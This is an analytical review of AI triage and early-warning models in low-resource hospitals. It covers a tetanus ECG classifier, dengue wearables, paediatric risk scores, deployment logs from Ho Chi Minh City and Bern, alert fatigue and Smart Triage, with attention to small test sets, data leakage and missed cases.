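The 570 test windows came from 19 recordings, 12 mild and 7 severe, with 30 windows from each. (The paper's text gives 18 recordings, which does not match its window count.) Windows from one recording look alike because they come from the same heart on the same day. The precision of the 0.82 therefore depends mostly on the seven severe recordings and very little on the 210 windows cut from them.

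If the 210 windows were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity would be about 76% to 87%. Counting each recording as one observation gives about 45% to 96%. This interval is slightly too wide, because windows from the same recording don't agree perfectly, but it is much more accurate than the first. The same calculation for specificity, with 12 mild recordings, gives about 57% to 96%. Lu and colleagues got their margin of ± 0.05 on the sensitivity by training the network five times on the same split of the data, so it reflects random variation in training but not in which patients were in the test set.

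On the ward where 50 of 100 patients are severe, this uncertainty changes the decision. At a specificity of 85%, about one in 22 cleared patients would be severe if sensitivity were 96%, and about two in five if it were 45%. If sensitivity and specificity were both at the bottom of their intervals, they would add up to barely more than 100%, and the classifier would select patients hardly better than chance.

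The paper also compares eight networks on these same 19 recordings and proposes the best one, which tends to overstate that network's performance. Adding channel-wise attention raised the number of severe windows found from 122 to 171, a gain of 49, which is less than two recordings' worth.

Lu and colleagues also tested a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on standard measures of heart rate variability. This simpler model had a higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) than the neural network. Nineteen recordings are too few to show which model is better, but a hospital with little computing power would have good reason to start with the random forest.

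### The same patients in training and test

Lu and colleagues split their data by recording, not by patient. The 178 recordings came from 110 patients, so at least 68 patients must have contributed two. If the split was random, about 12 of the 19 test recordings came from patients whose other recording was in the training set.

This is called patient leakage. Heart traces differ from person to person, so a network can do well on a familiar patient by matching the trace to the person, without learning anything about tetanus. The shortcut would have worked here. Ho and colleagues report that 40 of the 110 patients had severe disease on day 1 and 62 on day 5, and that everyone who improved moved from grade 2 to grade 1. So 22 patients went from mild to severe, none went from severe to mild, and the other 88 had the same label on both days. A model that only recognised the patient and repeated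 the earlier label would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the network.

None of this shows that the network took the shortcut, but the test could not have detected it, and the confidence intervals above don't account for that possibility. Keeping each patient's two recordings on the same side of the split would have removed the doubt.

### Severe disease or a ventilator

The heart trace probably contains information about tetanus, since Ho and colleagues found that the heartbeat varied less in the more severe groups in each of their comparisons.

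Patients with grades 3 and 4 were consistently on ventilators and patients with grades 1 and 2 were not, so the classifier may be partly detecting ventilation rather than severity. Ho and colleagues warn that treatment may explain some of the differences they saw. Ventilation for tetanus usually comes with drugs that paralyse the muscles, which would remove muscle noise from the trace, and a neural network could pick up on that. This would not lower the classifier's score in this unit, but would make it much less accurate on a general ward, where the patients it most needs to find are not yet ventilated. A better test would use recordings from the hours before ventilation began.

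The time from first symptom to admission, which a nurse can get by asking, was an important predictor in all three of Ho and colleagues' comparisons, with shorter times associated with worse disease. Lu and colleagues compared their network only with other models of the heart trace, so it is unclear how much the patch adds to this information.

Accuracy figures cover only patients with a readable signal. Ho and colleagues could analyse 82 of 110 recordings from day 1 and 80 of 110 from day 5, so about a quarter were unusable. If a ward cleared patients whose patch recordings were unreadable, sensitivity would fall from 0.82 to about 0.60. If it flagged them instead, it would use monitors on many patients who were only mildly ill.

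### Later tetanus models

The same group has since tried several other networks. *Tetanus Severity Classification in Low-Middle Income Countries through ECG Wearable Sensors* (2024) feeds the heart trace into a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, without first turning it into a picture. It uses the same numbers of mild and severe windows for training and testing as the 2022 study, so the severe test windows very probably come from the same seven recordings.

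The transformer had a sensitivity of 0.89, a specificity of 0.78 and an AUC of 0.84. Its AUC is the same as the older network's, so it seems to miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, which a hospital could also achieve by lowering the older network's threshold. Sensitivity varied by ± 0.13 across five training runs, roughly the difference one recording would make. The paper also reports that 165 of 210 severe windows were classified correctly, which is 79% and does not match the sensitivity of 0.89.

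The paper reports that the transformer does not outperform the group's earlier image-based models, including a hybrid of the two kinds of network and a version that needs only 20 seconds of heart trace. Better architectures are unlikely to help much while the test set stays this small. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 paper tests its model on patients from another hospital or on patients during their care.

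### Dengue at the same hospital

The Hospital for Tropical Diseases also treats about 30,000 dengue patients a year. Most recover without trouble, but in some the blood vessels leak fluid until blood pressure collapses, a state called dengue shock. Researchers there tested a reusable finger sensor that shines light through the skin and records the pulse as a wave. It costs $100 to $150.

Ming, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting deterioration in dengue using a low cost wearable*, trained on 132 patients and tested on 21 others, unlike the tetanus studies, which did not keep each patient's data in only one of the two sets. The model had to predict, two hours ahead, when a patient would be at low risk, defined as two severity scores below 6 and no shock or serious bleeding. With the pulse wave alone, the AUC was 0.58, not far above guessing. Adding age, symptoms and other simple clinical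 facts raised it to 0.83.

This model's reported precision of 0.69 is for predictions of low risk, so it is a negative predictive value. About three in ten of the periods predicted to be low risk led to a state that was not. Many of those patients were probably only just over the limits, since very high scores were rare in the cohort, but the model would still be a poor basis for sending people home.

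The same team's model for predicting shock may be useful for triage even though only 16% of its alarms were right, because it caught 97% of the periods that led to shock. If shock was as common among the test patients as in the whole cohort, about 10% of periods, the model flagged roughly 63% of periods, and fewer than 1% of the rest led to shock. If these figures held up in many more than 21 patients, a ward could use a test like this to relax observation for a third of its patients.

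*Towards a machine-learning assisted non-invasive classification of dengue severity* (Karolcik, Manginas and colleagues, 2024) used the same sensor at the same hospital and got a much better result from the pulse wave alone. Its network sorted adults into three severity classes with 78% accuracy. This may be because it classified patients' present state rather than predicting the next two hours, but there are two other possible explanations.

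Leakage between training and test data may have inflated the reported accuracy. The paper describes five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, but it does not say whether all of a patient's windows stayed in the same fifth. Cutting the windows to an eighth of their length raised the number of training samples from about 9,000 to 75,000 and the accuracy from 69% to 78%. The extra data could explain that gain, but so could near-copies of the test windows in the training set.

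Treatment is another possible confounder. The classes correspond to whether doctors treated the patient in an ordinary ward, the emergency department or intensive care. In the team's simpler random forest, one of the most influential inputs was the constant part of the signal, which depends mainly on finger thickness. Karolcik and colleagues point out that fluid therapy can make fingers swell. A model that detects this swelling is identifying patients who received a lot of fluid, which doctors already know.

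Lyle, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence-based approach to identify volume status*, asked the narrower question of whether a patient with dengue shock has too little fluid in the circulation or has just been refilled. They split the data by patient and reported a sensitivity of 0.81 (13 of 16 patients, from their counts) and a specificity of 0.70.

The sensor's failure rate may matter more than any of these scores. Ming and colleagues enrolled 250 patients and left out 97 for poor or missing data. Lyle and colleagues kept only about 13% of the signal segments they sampled. These losses are unlikely to be spread evenly across patients. Ming and colleagues note that poor blood flow to the fingers may weaken the signal, and poor blood flow is a sign of shock. They also excluded patients who could not wear the device, including those with delirium and agitation.

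### Risk models for children

Two models for children use ordinary clinical measurements and are based on data from far more patients. Chandna, Keang and colleagues (2024), in *A Prognostic Model for Critically Ill Children*, studied 1,550 consecutive emergency admissions to a children's intensive care unit in Siem Reap, Cambodia, of whom 97 died. Their model had an AUC of 0.84 for predicting death, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for most of the nine existing scores they tried.

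The positive likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp), sets the effective expansion of capacity. The negative likelihood ratio is (1 − Se) / Sp. Multiplying the odds of the condition before the test by the positive ratio after a positive result, or the negative ratio after a negative result, gives the odds after the test. At the reported threshold, the model flagged 13% of the children, with a positive ratio of 5.75 and a negative ratio of 0.47.

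Solving the two equations gives a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 90%, so the model flagged about 56 of the 97 children who died and missed the other 41. The risk of death was about 28% among flagged children and 3% among the rest, against 6.3% overall. A negative likelihood ratio of 0.47 roughly halves the risk, which is not enough to justify withdrawing care from anyone.

The same model is useful, however, for allocating something scarce. If the unit could give extra attention to 13 of every 100 children, using the model to choose them would reach 4.4 times as many of those who later died as choosing at random. Three of the older scores had slightly lower negative likelihood ratios, 0.40 to 0.46, so at the published thresholds they were slightly safer for ruling children out, but they raised many more false alarms. The comparison shows that performance at a threshold chosen for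 one purpose is a poor guide to performance for another. The model also needs testing at a second hospital, as its developers acknowledge.

The other model is for primary care, where hospital referrals are the scarce resource. *Prediction of hospitalisation in young children with pneumonia in Malawi* (June 2026) describes a random forest trained on one group of children and tested on another. According to HospiMedica's *AI Tool Identifies Children With Pneumonia Requiring Hospital Care* (2026), the model draws on data from more than 2,500 children and combines breathing rate, temperature, heart rate, oxygen level, nutrition and household conditions. Current referral rules rely on warning signs, which many children who died of pneumonia in earlier studies did not have.

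The AUC was 0.87. The area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value across thresholds, was 0.57. The expected calibration error was 0.16, meaning predicted risks differed from observed rates by about 16 percentage points on average. Calibration matters more here than on a ward that only ranks its patients, because a health worker in a village clinic sees one child at a time and has to use a fixed cut-off. An error of 16 points can put many children on the wrong side of that cut-off.

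Hospital admission is also an imperfect measure of need, because it depends on a clinician's decision and often on distance and money. A model trained to predict it may therefore learn which patients tend to be admitted as well as which ones need admission.

### Moving a model from Britain to Vietnam

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, measured how AI models perform when moved to a poorer country. They trained models in Oxford on data from about 115,000 patients to recognise COVID-19 from routine blood tests and vital signs taken on arrival. They then tested the models on four groups of British patients and on patients from two Vietnamese hospitals, including the Hospital for Tropical Diseases.

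With the inputs available in all the hospitals, the AUC was about 0.76 to 0.82 in Britain, but the neural network's AUC was 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi. The team had set the threshold for 85% sensitivity. Sensitivity stayed high, at 91% and 83%, but reporting it alone would have hidden the fall in specificity to 14% and 16%. In Hanoi, sensitivity and specificity add up to 0.99, so the model chose patients no better than chance. In Ho Chi Minh City, where three-quarters of the patients had COVID-19, about two-thirds of the few patients the model cleared were infected.

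Further training on some of the patients from Ho Chi Minh City raised the Oxford model's AUC to 0.71 there and 0.65 in Hanoi. A model trained only on the Ho Chi Minh City patients reached 0.66 and 0.64. Starting from the Oxford model was therefore somewhat better than training from scratch, but no version came close to the Oxford model's performance in Britain.

The drop cannot be attributed to the country alone, because the patient groups also differed. The British data covered everyone admitted through emergency departments, of whom 4 to 12% had COVID-19. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at infectious disease hospitals, and 65 to 75% had COVID-19. Many of the others had serious infections that are much harder to distinguish from COVID-19 than an injury such as a broken leg. The same model might also have failed in a British intensive care unit. Some of the Vietnamese data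 also contained probable errors, such as a haemoglobin value that appears to have been recorded in the wrong units.

The tetanus classifier was trained on local patients, which avoids the worst of this problem. But the hospitals that most need it are smaller, have few monitors and refer their sickest patients elsewhere, so their patients will differ from those in a specialist intensive care unit.

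### An assistant that withholds nothing

The Vietnamese unit has also tested AI in a role where mistakes do much less harm. Lung ultrasound is cheap and uses no radiation, but the images are hard to read. In *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, Phung, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) describe a tool they built to label five common patterns on the screen while the doctor scans. In a survey of 276 doctors from around Vietnam, beginners read 69% of clips correctly and experts 95%, but only four of the doctors were experts.

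The team then tested the tool prospectively at the bedside. Fourteen non-expert clinicians scanned seven patients with dengue shock. They identified the pattern correctly in 93% of clips with the tool and 68% without it, and took a median of 5 seconds per clip instead of 12. On recorded clips, accuracy rose less, from 69% to 83%, and on one pattern it fell slightly, from 63% to 59%. Seven patients are too few to show how large the benefit is.

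The tool suggests a label, and the doctor makes the decision with the image still in view. A careful doctor can overrule a wrong label, although a hurried one may not. With a triage classifier, the doctor would not have the image to check, so the same accuracy is easier to accept in a tool that assists the doctor than in one used for triage.

The ultrasound study also made the right comparison, between clinicians' performance with and without the tool. The tetanus and dengue studies tested the model alone, so they cannot show how much it would add to doctors' judgement.

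### The evidence in 2026

Larger studies from emergency departments report similar results. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies published up to the end of 2025. They could pool four, all of adults in emergency departments who might need critical care or deteriorate. The pooled AUC was 0.874, and they estimate that the AUC in a new setting would be between 0.80 and 0.92. In the four studies, the AI models' AUCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than those of conventional triage.

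The advantage is consistent, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many patients would be missed. Too few studies reported sensitivity and specificity at comparable thresholds for the reviewers to pool them. Calibration and testing at outside hospitals were also poorly reported. Using assumed prevalence and thresholds, the reviewers roughly project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. The formal scales they list as comparators in the accuracy studies are the Korean scale and the American Emergency Severity Index, so the results don't show whether AI would beat the South African or interagency tools.

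Poor hospitals also have fewer measurements to put into a model. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026) estimated how much this reduces accuracy, using American emergency records from the first hour of 10,000 adults' first visits. With all the available information, including laboratory tests, the best model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.81. With only vital signs and simple bedside observations, the best AUC was about 0.75.

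The modest loss suggests that a clinic without a laboratory can still run a useful model. But the reduced model was more fragile than the paper's description of "graceful degradation" implies. Removing any one vital sign cut the AUC to below 0.60, perhaps because those versions also dropped the indicators of consciousness and oxygen support. Heart rate alone had an AUC of 0.54. Together with the dengue result of 0.58 for the pulse wave, this suggests that one cheap sensor may not detect deterioration in general. Tetanus may be an exception because the disease acts directly on the nerves that control the heart. The cohort was also unusually sick, with 12% dying and 45% going to intensive care within a day. Deleting columns from American records also does not reproduce the conditions of an understaffed ward.

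*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICUGuardian, a system of several language-model agents that share a running memory of each patient, reassess the patient every hour and raise alerts. The team tested it by replaying American intensive care records hour by hour and hiding later data at each step. This keeps the system from using future information, a common fault in retrospective studies.

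The replay covered 317.5 patient-days and included 61 times when doctors started a major treatment, such as a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure. ICUGuardian gave a timely warning for 79% of them, with 271 alerts in total. A single agent using the same language model caught 41% with 876 alerts, and conventional machine-learning models and fixed rules caught between 23% and 49%. Three intensive care doctors reviewed 46 of the alerts and judged the timing appropriate in 83% of their assessments.

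These are large gains over older methods, and memory seems to account for much of the reduction in repeated alerts. But the replay used about 790 time-stamped entries per patient per day. A unit that records vital signs on paper every few hours could not supply that many, so its records are the main constraint. The replay also cannot show how staff would have responded to an alert, or whether acting on it earlier would have helped the patient.

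### How many patients would be enough

The precision of a study's sensitivity estimate depends largely on how many patients in the test set have the condition. The table gives intervals for the other studies where they can be calculated, using the same method as for the tetanus recordings. These intervals assume that cases are independent and don't account for leakage or differences between hospitals.

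| Study | Cases in the test | Sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, tetanus | 7 severe recordings | 82% | 45–96% |
| Lyle and colleagues, dengue | 16 low-fluid states | 81% | 57–93% |
| Yang and colleagues, ICUGuardian | 61 treatment starts | 79% | 67–87% |
| Chandna and colleagues, children | 97 deaths | 58% | 48–67% |

Estimating a sensitivity of about 82% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 57 severely ill patients, and estimating it to within five points takes about 230. At its usual admission rate, the unit in Ho Chi Minh City could recruit 57 in under six months and 230 in less than two years, if most patients agreed to take part and their patches worked.

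Even then, the records would not contain the outcome that matters most for triage, which is how quickly a nurse on a normal ward would notice that the classifier had called a severe patient mild. Every patient in the tetanus study was already in intensive care when the patch recorded their heart, and none of the severe patients whom the classifier called mild went to a normal ward because of it.

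## Records from systems in live use

A log kept while a model runs on a working ward can capture how staff respond to alerts, how the model changes doctors' behaviour, and which readings arrived late or never arrived. Stored records can't show the first two, because the doctors who produced the data had no model.

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose MedLog, a standard format for such logs. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields covering the time and software version, the model, whoever or whatever called it, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate working, the output shown to staff, the outcome and any feedback. The software opens the record when the model starts, so that even a run that crashes is logged, and adds the outcome later. The team tried the format in four places. The two relevant to triage are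 the tetanus unit in Ho Chi Minh City and an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland.

### Fifteen tetanus patients

The Vietnamese pilot ran for 289 days at the hospital where Lu and colleagues had collected heart traces for their classifier. It used a different model, which takes the pulse wave from an oximeter and is meant to separate the most severe form of tetanus from all other stages, whereas the earlier classifier grouped grades 3 and 4 together. The pilot therefore can't confirm the earlier accuracy figures.

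The oximeter sent its signal by Bluetooth to a bedside tablet, which passed it to a modest laptop with 16 GB of memory. The laptop ran the model on three to five minutes of signal at a time. When the predicted probability of severe disease passed 50%, the system alerted a study doctor not involved in the patient's care, who then assessed the patient. The staff treating the patients did not know about the alerts, so for them this was close to a silent evaluation, in which a model runs on live patients without its output reaching the people treating them. Their judgement of when a patient became severely ill was therefore independent of the model, but the pilot can't show whether alerts would have changed anyone's care.

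The log has 3,406 records from 15 patients, or about 227 alerts per patient. Clinicians annotated 1,105 of them. Alerts became more frequent as patients got worse but stayed frequent while they recovered. Noori and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too few recovering patients. More than 70% of the patients in its tetanus training data came from studies that stopped recording on day 5, about when the disease peaks. Magnesium treatment and weaning from the ventilator also change the pulse wave.

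This is a serious fault for triage, because a ward short of monitors needs to know when it can move one to another patient. A model that keeps flagging recovering patients would keep monitors on the patients who need them least. The problem could be larger than the pilot shows, since its analysis of patients' trajectories covers only the first 100 hours after enrolment and recovery from tetanus can take weeks or months.

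Between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., 39.8% of the model's alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% during the day. Noori and colleagues suggest that nursing and procedures disturb the signal in the daytime. If so, high-confidence alerts should also be more common on weekends, which are usually quieter, but they were rarer then (13.2%) than on weekdays (21.4%). With only 15 patients, one or two people with unusual signals could have produced either difference.

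If all four percentages cover the same alerts, at most about 27% of alerts came at night, although night made up half the hours. The model may have raised fewer alerts then, or the oximeters may have recorded less. The log has no data on hours without an alert, so it can't be used to tell which. Whatever the cause, a ward that gave monitors only to patients scoring above 90% might make different choices at midnight than at noon.

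### Dismissed alerts

The system counted an alert as "handled" if the doctor interacted with it and "ignored" if not. Doctors ignored more alerts in patients with grade 4 disease than in milder cases, even though they were more likely to judge alerts correct in sicker patients. So an ignored alert was not necessarily a false one. The doctors may have been tired of alerts, unsure what to do with them, or already aware that the patient was severely ill, in which case ignoring the alert did no harm. This analysis covers only alerts between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m., when study doctors were available, so it leaves out the night alerts, for which the model's confidence was highest.

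Noori and colleagues looked more closely at one patient's progression to grade 4. The doctor confirmed eight alerts. The team also counted as correct five alerts that the doctor had dismissed or marked as uncertain but that came within six hours before the patient reached grade 4. It counted another 24 as false because they came more than six hours away from that point. That made 13 of 37 alerts correct, about a third. The team left out alerts that the doctor blamed on a noisy signal, and including them would have lowered the share.

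The five dismissed alerts suggest that the model can detect deterioration before a doctor does, but they came from one patient out of 15, and with alerts this frequent, some would fall inside any six-hour window by chance. The patient's heart rate was 137 beats per minute during the dismissed alerts, compared with 112 in stable periods and 126 during the false alerts. A fixed heart-rate limit on an ordinary oximeter might have given much the same warning, but the pilot did not test this.

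### Why nobody could count the missed cases

Noori and colleagues do not report how many cases the system missed in Ho Chi Minh City, and they could not have counted them from the log alone. The system created a record only when the probability passed 50%, so the log would have no record of a patient becoming severely ill while the model scored them at 30%. The team could have compared the alerts with the treating staff's notes to look for patients who got worse without any warning. Even then, a missing alert could have meant a low score, a displaced probe or a tablet that had lost its connection.

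Without the scores below 50%, nobody can calculate the model's sensitivity, specificity or negative predictive value. A ward using the model for triage would not know how many of the patients the model cleared were severely ill. All 15 patients were in intensive care, as were those in the earlier tetanus study.

Hospitals that use a classifier for triage would do better to keep every score and save space on other data than to log selectively. A model that runs every five minutes produces 288 scores per patient per day, which take up almost no space if the waveforms are stored separately or deleted. Noori and colleagues recommend that hospitals with little infrastructure log selectively, keeping more detail for high-risk cases, but they acknowledge that this skews the record towards cases that already look unusual.

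### Old laboratory results in Bern

The Bern hospital is much better equipped, but its log includes every prediction, so it shows how risk scores changed for patients the model did not flag. The model, BEACON, warns of circulatory and respiratory failure and recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes. Its developers trained it on data from more than 55,000 patients. The pilot covered 212 admissions over 114 days.

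One of BEACON's inputs is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Noori and colleagues looked at predicted risk in the eight hours before patients went into circulatory failure. The average was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old. When the result was more than 22 hours old, the average was 0.01, a score that a doctor would probably have found reassuring.

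The likely reason is that doctors order lactate tests when they are worried. In the training data, patients with fresh results were often about to get worse, while patients with old results were mostly stable. BEACON seems to have learned to treat the age of the result as a sign of how worried the doctors were. Such information is useful on average. *Alert-List Concordance*, a 2026 paper on sepsis prediction, cites a study of American intensive care records in which the pattern of missing measurements alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.68. But when a model relies on such information, its output partly reflects what the doctors already think. It will do worst on patients whose deterioration the doctors have not noticed, and a ward needs a triage tool most for those patients.

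BEACON's developers looked for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one. They resampled their test data to imitate evenly spaced measurements, but they excluded the times when blood pressure or lactate was missing because they could not label them. Results are most likely to be out of date at those times.

Some of the fall from 0.18 to 0.01 may be less worrying than it appears, because the figures come from 72 patients and compare different hours. Patients with old results may also have looked well until they suddenly deteriorated, which no model could have given much warning of.

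The Bern team's result suggests a danger for tools that reduce testing, but the team did not study one. If a classifier that uses laboratory results clears a patient and the ward then stops ordering tests, the score would fall as the last result gets older, making the patient look safer whatever their condition. This is an inference, though *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns of similar feedback loops when models use clinicians' actions as inputs.

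The loop could be worse in a poor hospital, where a result may be old because the laboratory ran out of reagents or the family could not pay. A model trained in Bern would treat the old result as a sign of good health. *Implementing early warning systems for sepsis recognition in African healthcare settings* describes irregular monitoring, scarce oximeters and paper records across African hospitals, so gaps in the data would be common. A wearable sensor does not depend on the laboratory, but it collects data only while the patient wears it. If a ward clears a tetanus patient and gives the sensor to someone else, the first patient's score is no longer updated.

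One remedy is to withhold the score when the data are inadequate. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, discards scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at four health systems for this reason. A missing score is less misleading than a falsely low one, but staff need another way to assess those patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines reserving a fixed share of alerts for patients without laboratory results.

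### More tests after an alarm

Doctors in Bern ordered more lactate tests after BEACON raised an alarm. 74% of patients had a test within four hours of a new alarm, compared with 60% after randomly chosen moments without an alarm in the same patients' stays. After adjusting for the time since the last test, patients were 1.84 times as likely to be tested at any given moment after an alarm (95% interval 1.29 to 2.62).

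The break-even calculation for triage left out follow-up tests after an alarm. If each alarm prompts extra blood tests, the classifier saves fewer tests, and one that raises many false alarms could increase the laboratory's work. The extra tests would also give flagged patients fresher data than cleared patients, which could widen the gap between their scores.

The Bern records don't prove that the alarms caused the tests. Some doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves and would have ordered the test anyway. Some tests may also have come earlier than planned without adding to the total. The pilot logged only the patients whose doctors received BEACON's alerts, as part of a randomised trial, so it has no comparison group to show how many tests doctors would have ordered without the alerts.

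### Missed cases on two Indian wards

Two Indian hospitals counted deteriorating patients who had no alert. Both used a sensor sheet under the mattress that measures heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, with nearly the same fixed alert limits. The limits are rules rather than a learned classifier, but staff receive the alerts in the same way.

Yadav, Dandu and colleagues (2024), in *Early detection of deteriorating patients in general wards*, studied 706 patients on two medical wards of a public hospital in Lucknow, where the alerts did not affect care. Lakshman, Gopal and Khurdi (2025), in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*, analysed 905 patients at a private hospital in Bengaluru, where staff used the alerts and the system also tracked oxygen levels. The table covers the last 24 hours before a patient deteriorated or went home.

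| | Lucknow | Bengaluru |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff act on alerts? | No | Yes |
| Patients who deteriorated | 33 | 38 |
| of whom had no alert | 11 | 1 |
| Stable patients | 673 | 867 |
| of whom had an alert | 389 | 664 |
| Deteriorated, among all patients | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Deteriorated, among patients without an alert | 3.7% | 0.5% |

In Lucknow, patients without an alert were nearly as likely to deteriorate as patients in general, so the absence of an alert gave nurses little reassurance. Yadav and colleagues, some of whom work for the system's maker, report figures showing that two of the 33 patients who deteriorated had no alert at any point in their hospital stay, yet they write that all of them had one well in advance.

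Bengaluru's result looks much better, and oxygen monitoring may be the reason, since low oxygen accounted for 88% of the alerts in patients who deteriorated. But the live alerts could also have improved the figures, because Lakshman and colleagues defined deterioration as a transfer to intensive care. An alert may have prompted staff to examine a patient and arrange the transfer, which then counted as a success for the alert. A patient who died on the ward without an alert would not have counted as a missed case. The Lucknow design gives a more trustworthy estimate of how many patients such a system misses, because nobody acted on the alerts and deaths counted.

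*Application of an AI-Based Pediatric Early Warning Score* shows the opposite distortion. Children whose scores triggered a warning stayed in hospital longer and their care cost more, probably because they were sicker. Without a comparison group, live records can make the same kind of alert look helpful or harmful depending on how researchers define the outcome.

### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive too many alerts start to ignore them, including the correct ones. The Lucknow system raised 15,535 alerts over 84,448 hours of monitoring, or about 4.4 per patient per day. With one staff member for every 36 patients, that person would have received about 160 alerts a day, or one every nine minutes. Yadav and colleagues estimate that automatic measurement could save each staff member 140 minutes a day. The alerts would use up all of that time if each took one minute to deal with. Many of the alerts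 were repeats for the same patient, though, because the most urgent type recurs every ten minutes.

Continuous monitoring can still save time. In *Correction*, a notice amending their study of a monitoring system for severely ill children in Malawi, Mwale, Pell and colleagues (2025) report that staff estimated they spent 1.8 hours a day on monitoring after the system arrived, down from 3.3 hours. The system has no triage classifier.

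A log can show which alerts are safe to drop. Doctors in Bern complained that BEACON raised many alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came within the first hour. These early alarms were about as frequent in patients who later went into organ failure as in those who stayed stable, so they gave doctors almost no useful information, and the team stopped sending them. This may be the most practical result of the MedLog study, since it needed only the log and a few months of patient data.

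Muting alerts can do harm. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the Epic sepsis model silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they judged it by each patient's highest score, its AUC was 0.86. When they judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor receiving alerts experiences, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUC to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. If a patient who later develops sepsis sets off an early false alert, muting can block a later, correct one.

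The gap between the two methods exists partly because patients without sepsis went home after a median of 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm, while patients with sepsis stayed a median of 6.8 days. The hospitals in Boston also used the model without adjusting it to their own patients. Wong and colleagues studied versions adjusted to each health system, which had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours. Still, the published accuracy of an alert system may be a poor guide to the alerts that staff will receive.

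Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, had used decision-support tools before introducing an AI assistant. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda learned from those earlier tools that the assistant had to step in at key decisions without causing alert fatigue, and that the clinics needed to work closely with clinicians to get them to use it.

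### Performance after deployment

A threshold that works in one hospital may not work in another. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, on a scale of 0 to 100, across four health systems. The scores differed even though each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital that copied a threshold of 37 from another might miss many more cases than it expected.

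A model's performance can also change over time at the same hospital. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model that predicts hospital admission from 48 inputs, including the blood enzyme LDH. In March 2023 its laboratories switched to a new LDH test kit, and by mid-year Clalit's monitoring had detected a shift in the values. Noori and colleagues estimate that 18 months after the switch, the predicted risk would have moved by more than one percentage point in only about 1% of patients. The effect could be larger for a model that depends heavily on one test. A hospital that buys whichever reagents are available may also change kits more often. Monitoring for such shifts takes little effort because it requires only the inputs, not patients' outcomes.

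Detecting a real loss of accuracy is harder, because it takes many patients with known outcomes. In Bern, BEACON's AUC for circulatory failure was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. The team tracked this gap over successive 18-day periods, and in early 2026 it jumped to 0.31 and set off a warning. The gap then shrank again, and the team concluded that the jump probably came from the small number of patients in each period. A unit that treats fewer patients than Bern would get more false warnings like this or have to wait longer for a reliable one. The tetanus pilot had 14 men and only one woman, too few women to tell whether the model works equally well for both sexes.

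## Trials and before-and-after studies

The logs from Ho Chi Minh City and Bern have no comparison group, so they can't show whether patients fared better because a classifier was running. A randomised trial can show this because it assigns the classifier at random. A before-and-after study, which compares the same hospital in two periods, is cheaper, but its result also reflects anything else that changed between the periods. Either kind of study should measure whether staff acted differently, whether the hospital used fewer tests, drugs or beds, and whether patients did at least as well.

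### Smart Triage in Kenya and Uganda

Smart Triage is a digital system for sorting sick children when they arrive at hospital. Mawji, Li and colleagues (2022, *Smart triage*) derived its risk score from data on 1,612 children at Jinja Regional Referral Hospital in eastern Uganda. The score predicts whether the hospital will admit the child for more than a day, a proxy for how ill the child is. It uses nine inputs: age, heart rate, temperature, blood oxygen, upper-arm circumference (a sign of malnutrition), swelling, pallor, difficulty breathing, and whether the parent thinks the child needs admission.

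The formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. For a 16-month-old with a temperature of 37°C, a pulse of 130, an oxygen level of 97% and an arm circumference of 145 mm, the probability is about 4%. It rises to 21% if the parent thinks the child needs admission, and to 58% if the child's temperature is also 39°C instead of 37°C.

Staff give the family a coloured lanyard: green for a probability of up to 8%, yellow for up to 40% and red above that. A fixed list of danger signs can also raise a child's category whatever the score. In Jinja, the red group was 20% of the children but included 60% of those who needed admission and nine of the 11 who died. The green group was 41% of the children and included 9% of those who needed admission and none of those who died. Children with green lanyards still see a doctor, but later.

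In *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children*, Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues (2025) tested Smart Triage at four public hospitals in two countries between 2020 and 2022. In each country, one hospital used it and another served as a control. The main outcome was the time from arrival to the first intravenous antimicrobial (a drug against bacteria, malaria or another infection) among children who received one.

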